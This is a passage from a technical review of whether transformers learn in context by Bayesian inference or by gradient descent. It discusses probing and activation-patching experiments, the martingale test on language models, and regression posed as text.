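The method relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, whose probability doesn't change when their items are reordered. According to the theorem, such a sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden task and then generated each item from it independently. A long enough continuation therefore identifies one task. The training data are exchangeable, but a trained network only approximates them. The networks of Aswadi and colleagues also use learned position codes, so their architecture doesn't force them to ignore order.

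A weaker condition would also be enough, namely that the network's prediction does not drift on average as it reads its own answers. The Bayesian coin predictor from earlier satisfies this. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the average prediction after the next flip is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A network that drifted would sample tasks that its first prediction did not imply. Still weaker conditions allow some drift if it shrinks quickly enough.

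Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their networks. They cite tests showing that TabPFN, the transformer for small tables, violates the no-drift condition. Tests of one weaker condition on TabPFN have been inconclusive because they need too many samples. When the samples match a known posterior, that is good evidence that the method worked. The mismatch on unfamiliar prompts is harder to interpret, since either the network has a posterior that differs from both references or its continuations do not represent a posterior at all. Comparing only the first generated answer with the two references would help distinguish these explanations, because its distribution does not depend on the network's later behaviour.

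### Probes for X'y and the weight vector

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a frozen network's activations. Akyürek and colleagues probed a 16-layer transformer trained on four-dimensional tasks for the vector X'y and the OLS weight vector. They trained separate probes for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe takes a weighted average of the activations at all positions, using learned weights that are the same for every prompt, and then applies either a linear map or a small non-linear network.

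Both quantities became decodable deep in the network, X'y at around layer 7 and the weight vector at around layer 12. Both of the paper's constructions also compute X'y first. But the non-linear probes did better than the linear ones, so the trained network doesn't store these quantities in the simple linear form that the constructions use. With few examples, the probes relied mostly on the token of the latest answer, where a running estimate would be most up to date.

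As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a second transformer on tasks whose weight vector was always (1, 1, 1, 1), then probed it on prompts with varied weight vectors. The probes did much worse than on the original model, which rules out that they computed everything themselves from whatever any transformer stores. But the control network could make correct predictions in training without using the examples' answers, so training did not push it to retain them. Probes would probably do better on any network that learns from its prompt than on this control, whichever procedure the network uses.

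The choice of quantities also limits what the probes can distinguish. All the candidate estimators depend on X'y, and on noiseless prompts with at least four examples the OLS vector equals the true w, which any accurate predictor has to reflect somehow. As with decoding a posterior, successful probing shows only that the information is present. Akyürek and colleagues did not alter the decoded quantities to see whether the predictions changed.

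Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with exact versions of both accounts. For a fixed set of examples, the predictions of OLS, ridge and gradient descent are all linear in the query. The transformer's predictions were not fully linear when there were few examples, and became so only gradually as the prompt grew.

More recently, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, used a probe to try to recover the two coefficients of a linear function from the second version of TabPFN. The probe performed poorly when each dataset had its own coefficients and its own forward pass. When they merged the datasets into one table, with an extra column that identified the coefficients, it succeeded from about layer 6. They suspect that the probe relied on signatures of the individual datasets rather than a general code for the coefficients. Akyürek and colleagues'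 probes passed a harder test, since they worked on new prompts with new weight vectors.

### Editing the weight estimate

Researchers have to change a quantity inside a network to learn whether the network uses it. The comparisons of trained and constructed weights, layer-wise readouts and spectral signature covered in earlier sections do not alter any activations during a forward pass. The standard technique for altering them is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as setting an activation to the value it would have had under a different input. If the output then moves towards the output for that other input, the activation was sufficient to cause the difference.

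In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) report the closest test of an edited weight estimate. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and widths from 2 to 32, on noiseless one-dimensional tasks, y = wx. They fitted a map from w and w² to the activations, then used it to replace each prompt's encoded w with 0.5. If a network uses the encoded value, its next prediction should be 0.5x, whatever the examples were.

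| Result of the edit | Networks |
|---|---|
| Predictions followed the new w | 4 |
| Partial success | 5 |
| Failure | 16 |

In two of the partial successes, the networks seemed to encode w², and the edit produced predictions for both 0.5 and −0.5. This is good causal evidence, because damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such a specific mistake.

The failures are harder to interpret. Many of the smaller networks did not encode w, and Kantamneni and colleagues point out that they don't have to. The prediction (y₁/x₁)x₂ equals y₁(x₂/x₁), so a network can scale the old answer by the ratio of the inputs without computing w. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction for gradient descent also weights the answers by dot products between inputs and never stores the weight vector in one token. A failed edit is therefore not evidence against gradient descent, and a successful edit doesn't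 favour either account, because a Bayesian posterior mean, an OLS solution and an explicit gradient estimate would all respond in the same way.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) patched activations in a three-layer transformer trained on six-dimensional regression prompts that begin with a placeholder token. They copied the activation at an answer token in a prompt with examples into the placeholder of a prompt that otherwise contained only a query. The squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for predictions made without any information about the task.

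The copied activation must have carried more information about w than which of the six training clusters it came from. Knowing only the cluster would leave an error of 1.5 if the variance within a cluster is 1/4 in each direction, as Yang and colleagues report, or 0.375 if it is 1/16, which fits their baseline of 1.2 better. Both are larger than the observed error.

We would expect this from any procedure, Bayesian or not, that collects its estimate of w in a single token. It does not fit von Oswald and colleagues' basic construction, where a single example token can only contribute a multiple of its own input to the prediction, but other forms of gradient descent remain possible. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from the gradient-descent account and presents theoretical evidence that such task vectors also arise in linear-attention transformers.

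The result depends on the network and the prompt format. Yang and colleagues found no sign of a task vector when they put an extra token between each input and its answer, and they found less distinct vectors as models got deeper, up to eight layers. They suggest that deep models can compute the least-squares answer directly for each query and so rely less on a stored estimate. If so, editing a single token may work worst in the models whose predictions are closest to OLS.

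Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested a different intermediate quantity, the group of weights that a task uses. Each of their 16-dimensional tasks used one of four groups of four weights, with the other twelve weights at zero, so a network that infers the group can solve the task as a four-dimensional problem. From layer 5 onwards in a 12-layer transformer, the activations for the four groups were clearly separated. Han and colleagues replaced the layer 5 activations with the average for a chosen group.

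The error fell when Han and colleagues chose the correct group and rose considerably when they chose a wrong one. Earlier in training, the network separated only the first group from the other three, and swapping among those three had little or no effect. The improvement with the correct group is the most useful finding, because an edit that merely disrupted the network would be expected to raise the error. They also removed attention heads one at a time, and the groups appeared to depend on different sets of heads.

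Han and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference about the group, followed by a regression algorithm suited to it. Bai and colleagues' account predicts the effect because the network selects an algorithm, and Panwar and colleagues' account predicts it because the network averages over the possibilities. An account based on gradient descent on a single fixed loss does not predict it. One could test whether the network selects or averages by patching in a mixture of two groups' activations and checking whether its predictions blend those for the two groups or jump from one to the other. It would also help to know whether a network patched with the wrong group's activations makes the predictions of a regression on that group, because higher error alone could have other causes.

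### Causal tests outside linear regression

The best causal evidence that transformers represent a posterior comes from networks trained on Markov chains. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* studies two-layer networks trained on a finite set of chains. In networks that memorise these chains, the second attention layer averages information about neighbouring symbols into one vector. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain's transition probabilities. A linear decoder showed that the vector represents the posterior over the training chains more directly than it represents the counts of neighbouring symbols. Both results follow if the memorising networks predict from a posterior over the training chains.

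The same study cut individual connections between components by replacing the transmitted vector with its average. Memorising and generalising networks relied on different connections. Generalising networks look up earlier occurrences of the current symbol and copy what followed, so they don't need a stored set of chains.

The researchers also slowed the learning of the generalising circuit during training, which roughly doubled the number of chains at which networks began to generalise. This did not change the forward pass, so the loss and complexity of the two solutions stayed the same. An explanation based only on loss and complexity would therefore not predict the shift. At this boundary, the outcome seems to depend on which circuit forms first.

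Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, intervened on larger networks built for tabular data. In the second version of TabPFN, the predictions resemble a vote over the labelled rows, weighted by attention in one late layer. When they made that layer's attention uniform, classification accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the same as always guessing the most common class. They report a similar vote in the regression version. Another network, TabICLv2, was about as accurate but classified each row by the nearest class average.

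The Bayesian account describes what these networks are trained to output, but it does not predict either rule. A gradient step from zero also adds up answers weighted by similarity, but it does not average them, so gradient descent only loosely matches the similarity-weighted average.

### The missing experiment

None of these interventions tests the quantitative predictions that separate the accounts in noisy, multi-dimensional regression. Testing them would require two edits to a deep transformer, one to its weight estimate and one to its uncertainty.

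To test whether a transformer's later layers run gradient descent or Newton's iteration, an experimenter could add a small error to the weight estimate in a middle layer, along an eigenvector of X'X with eigenvalue λ, and measure how much of it survives in the output. With a step size of 0.2, each step of gradient descent on the squared error multiplies the added error by 1 − 0.2λ. If three steps remain, 51% of the error survives at λ = 1 and 0.8% at λ = 4. Newton's iteration computes each estimate from its approximate inverse and X'y, so none of the added error would survive in either direction. If the network had already finished computing w, all of the error would reach the output.

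The edit has to match how the network stores its estimate. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the estimate is spread over all the examples' residuals. The experimenter would therefore have to change every residual consistently, because changing only the query token would leave the added error in place even though the network runs gradient descent.

The second edit would test the posterior claim. For a single weight with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.25, and examples that give X'X = 0.75 and X'y = 0.5, the posterior mean is 0.5 and the posterior variance is 0.25. The experimenter doubles the variance encoded in the activations, then adds a new pair, x = 1 with y = 1. The table gives the prediction at the query x = 1 before and after the new pair.

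| What the network does | Before the new pair | After the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three below, without the edit | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Stores a posterior mean and variance and updates them | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Stores X'X and X'y and solves for w at each query | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Takes gradient steps on the original examples at each query | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first kind of network trusts the new answer more because the edit has made it less certain. In the second kind, a probe could decode the variance from X'X, so doubling it means lowering X'X to 0.25. This changes the estimate immediately, even before the new pair arrives. The third kind never uses a stored variance, so the edit has no effect. (The last row assumes enough steps on the ridge loss to converge.)

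A null result could also mean that the experimenter edited the wrong activations. Patching can test, without a probe, whether the network relies on any stored summary of the examples. A second prompt with X'X = 0.25 and X'y = 0.25 has the same posterior mean, 0.5, but twice the variance. If the network relies on such a summary, copying it from the second prompt into the first should leave the current prediction at 0.50 and raise the next one to 0.83. If the next prediction is still 0.75, the network is probably using the original examples.

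## Whether the findings carry over to language models

Researchers trained and tested the transformers in the regression experiments on the same kind of prompt. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) points out that language models are not trained on such prompts. They learn to predict the next word of ordinary text, and in-context learning is a by-product of that training.

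The Bayesian account is also harder to test on language models, because nobody knows the prior over tasks behind a large collection of text, so nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal prediction for most prompts. Aswadi and colleagues, by contrast, study transformers whose training sequences each start from a task drawn from a stated prior. The order of the pairs carries no information in their regression tasks, but the order of words and sentences carries much of a text's meaning.

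Examples can also serve a different purpose in a language prompt. In a regression prompt, they are the only source of information about w. But if a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with Germany, the examples indicate which question to answer, and the answer, Berlin, comes from training. Xie and colleagues' account, in which the model infers a hidden concept, suits such prompts well. Gradient descent on the examples could produce "Berlin" only if it started from features that already linked the city to Germany.

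### In-context learning as fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, make the case for extending the gradient-descent account to language models. They compare in-context learning with fine-tuning, which means training the model's own weights further on the examples. Their argument starts from an identity for linear attention. If the examples have keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, they contribute

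Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢ')q

to a token with query vector q. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding the matrix Σᵢ vᵢkᵢ' to a weight matrix. A gradient step on a linear layer adds a matrix of the same form, built from error signals and the layer's inputs. By analogy, Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

But the identity holds for any keys and values, including those of a network with random weights. It describes a gradient step only if the values are the error signals of some loss, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, where each value is a negated residual. Dai and colleagues don't specify such a loss, and they have to drop the softmax to get the identity, so their case depends on their experiments.

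The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification datasets. Each model either received up to 32 examples in its prompt or was trained on them. That training took one step per example and updated only the key and value matrices.

| Measure | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | – |
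| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

The first row is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. With examples in its prompt, the smaller model classified 75.5% of all validation texts correctly, averaged over the datasets, compared with about 64% after fine-tuning. The prompted model could therefore have shared most of fine-tuning's corrections even if the two methods had little in common. The other similarities are above their baselines but far from 1.

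*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the smaller model with a stricter baseline, an untrained network that cannot learn in context. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity of the changes in attention outputs was 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network. The similarity of the changes in attention weights was 0.22 for the trained network and 0.15 for the untrained one, though most of that gap came from one dataset.

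They also found a flaw in the original output measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to unit length before subtracting the output without examples, which can leave a shared component in both differences. Two unrelated random changes can then have a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ in how information flows. In a forward pass, each layer depends only on the layers before it, while the gradient for a layer also depends on later layers. When Deutch and colleagues trained each layer on a prediction made from that layer alone, the similarity between the output changes from fine-tuning and in-context learning rose to 0.167. This supports a looser analogy, but the match is still poor.

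### Different outputs and sensitivity to order

Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning instead of the internal changes. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, one to eight examples from four text-classification datasets, then fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes. They measured accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and how closely the probabilities of the shared tokens agreed. The two methods differed on all three measures. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the outputs less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did.

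Part of the gap reflects overfitting. On a news-classification dataset, accuracy was 42% after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69% after fine-tuning on 512. Fine-tuning to convergence on a handful of examples is also a poor stand-in for the few gradient steps that a forward pass might take.

Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix, to imitate the small hidden model in the regression papers. This doesn't test von Oswald and colleagues' account, in which the hidden weight vector exists only in the activations for one prompt. Shen and colleagues also argue that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, whereas the real ones are much less sparse. This is also weak evidence, because rotating the vectors in the residual stream would give the same construction few zeros.

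Shen and colleagues' evidence about order is stronger. When they reordered eight examples, LLaMA's predictions changed, and by more than those of models fine-tuned with order-dependent versions of gradient descent. This rules out both order-independent candidates: exact gradient descent on all the examples at once, and exact Bayesian inference that treats the examples as independent draws from one task.

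### The claim that survives

von Oswald and colleagues describe their own evidence as coming from self-attention-only transformers trained on simple regression tasks. One can fairly object that such evidence doesn't explain how GPT learns from a prompt. The match was closest for a single linear layer, and it weakened with softmax attention and greater depth, both of which language models have. The models also trained on whole regression datasets, so they never had to work out which task a prompt posed.

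Attention can take gradient steps within a forward pass, and training on linear regression leads a linear-attention layer to do so. The failure of the fine-tuning analogy does not undermine this narrower claim because, as Deutch and colleagues note, "gradient descent" means different things in the two lines of work. Dai and colleagues' gradients would update the language model itself, while those in the regression papers update a small function of the prompt's examples.

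The main comparisons with fine-tuning date from 2022 and 2023 and used models with at most 7 billion parameters. The newer experiments described below test Bayesian predictions and regression accuracy rather than repeating these comparisons.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the Bayesian account without knowing the prior. They checked the no-drift condition from the previous section, which statisticians call the martingale property. Any Bayesian who treats the order of the data as irrelevant satisfies this condition, because their prediction for the next item is also their prediction for any later item.

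Suppose a coin predictor that violates the condition gives heads a probability of 2/3, then moves to 0.9 after a sampled head and 0.5 after a sampled tail. Its average probability of heads becomes 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.77, so it has risen without any new data.

Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tasks, GPT-4. They checked whether the average of the sampled items drifted and whether the correlation between successive items changed. They compared both results with the range produced by a Bayesian reference model.

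| Data in the prompt | Items sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of three coins |
| 50 coin flips | 100 | More frequent departures |
| 100 Gaussian numbers with mean −1 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly outside |
| 80 patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both outside |

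They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as the number of coin flips grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to that rate.

Long samples make the test harsher because, as Falck and colleagues note, a model's small chance of going off course at each step accumulates. At 1% per step, the chance of going off course at least once reaches 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore relied mainly on short samples, where accumulated error is a less plausible explanation for the failures on Gaussian numbers and patient records.

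The test used by Falck and colleagues supports the conclusion that these models do not treat the data as exchangeable, which is narrower than their conclusion that in-context learning in the models is not Bayesian. A Bayesian who thought the flips might alternate between heads and tails would also fail the test, because that hypothesis gives different predictions for the next flip and the one after it. Text contains such patterns, so a model trained on it could reasonably give them some probability. Passing the test proves little by itself, since a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.9 passes whatever the outcomes of the flips.

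### Newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked each model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and recorded the exact probability it gave each option. On an example question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. So the early violation recurs in newer models, although this test used ordinary questions instead of coin flips or Gaussian numbers.

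The later stability is weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because a rule that repeats each answer in proportion to how often it has already appeared has no average drift, yet learns nothing about the question. Accuracy on a commonsense benchmark also fell, from 78% when Llama answered directly to 50% when Kim and colleagues used the long-run frequencies of its repeated answers. Starting the list with five independently sampled answers reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%.

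Some drift also appears in transformers trained specifically for Bayesian prediction. *Position* (2025), a paper on prior-data fitted networks, reports that the networks' predictions become slightly too narrow over the first few sampled steps and then stabilise. A model can therefore drift slightly at first and still approximate Bayesian prediction well.

Tests on real data favour the Bayesian account more than tests on a model's own samples do. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models broadly follow Bayesian updates in experiments with biased coins. The models' errors came mainly from poor priors, and enough observed flips outweighed those priors.

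Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much this raises log loss. They tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. After 256 coin flips, the 7-billion-parameter model's log loss was only 0.02 bits per flip higher than that of the Bayesian predictions. But by then simple frequency counts give almost the same predictions as the Bayesian method, so the close match does little to show which method the model uses.

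Chlon and colleagues also traced much of the order sensitivity to the codes that mark each token's position. When they restarted the position count at every example, the variation between orders fell about 21-fold, while the log loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. On a control task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Order sensitivity therefore comes partly from a mechanism that language models need for other tasks.

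### Regression written as text

Language models can also do regression when the numbers appear as text. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models 50 examples each. On a linear task where only one of three inputs mattered, the mean absolute error was 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.12 for ordinary linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for random forests. The experimenters had rounded the inputs to two decimals, which alone would cause an error of about 0.12 with the task's typical weights, so Claude 3 Opus was close to the best possible accuracy. But as in the earlier experiments on long, noiseless prompts, we can't tell from this accuracy which procedure the model used.

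Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, extended such tests to newer models, including Qwen-3 with up to 32 billion parameters. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, for which the Bayes-optimal prediction is known, and gave the models up to 49 noisy examples. The models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression and were well below the errors expected from copying the nearest example's answer.

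However, the copying baseline is easy to beat. Akata and colleagues give the function values and the noise the same variance, 0.001. Copying a noisy answer then has an expected squared error of at least 0.002, which is no better than always predicting zero. The fall in error as examples accumulate is better evidence of learning than beating this baseline. With few examples, some models had lower errors than Gaussian-process regression. No predictor can do this on average if the regression uses the true prior, so either chance produced those results or the regression was not quite optimal.

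Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' priors by finding which Gaussian process made their predictions most probable. Processes that generate rough functions fitted best. But rough processes allow a wider range of answers, and they also seemed to fit best when the predictions came from a smooth process. Correcting for this removed the preference for roughness in some cases, but a preference for functions that vary over short distances remained. Further training on smooth functions shifted the models towards smoothness, so a prior inferred for a language model may no longer hold after more training.

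Chlon and colleagues ran the regression test that best distinguishes the accounts, because it compares whole distributions. They wrote the inputs and answers as a string of numbers and recorded the probabilities that Qwen2.5 gave to the next digit. They then compared these probabilities with the Bayesian predictive distribution and with a distribution centred on the OLS prediction. The two reference distributions have nearly the same mean, but the Bayesian one widens when the examples leave w uncertain.

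| Examples, one input variable | KL divergence from Bayesian prediction (bits) | KL divergence from OLS prediction (bits) | Prompts on which Bayesian prediction was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.43 | 95% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 93% |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 86% |

These figures are for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 14-billion one gave similar results. Qwen's uncertainty rose and fell with the Bayesian uncertainty from query to query, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.74. Being vague about every answer might also bring a model closer to the wider reference, but the correlations show that vagueness is not the whole explanation. With four examples, the model was closer to the Bayesian prediction (0.77 bits away) than to OLS, but it was not close to either.

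Chlon and colleagues also edited the model's activations on the coin-flip task. They copied a small, learned part of the activations from a prompt with one count of heads into a prompt with another. This restored 85% to 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses a stored summary of the flips. A Bayesian predictor and a simple frequency estimate both depend on that summary, so the result does not distinguish between them.
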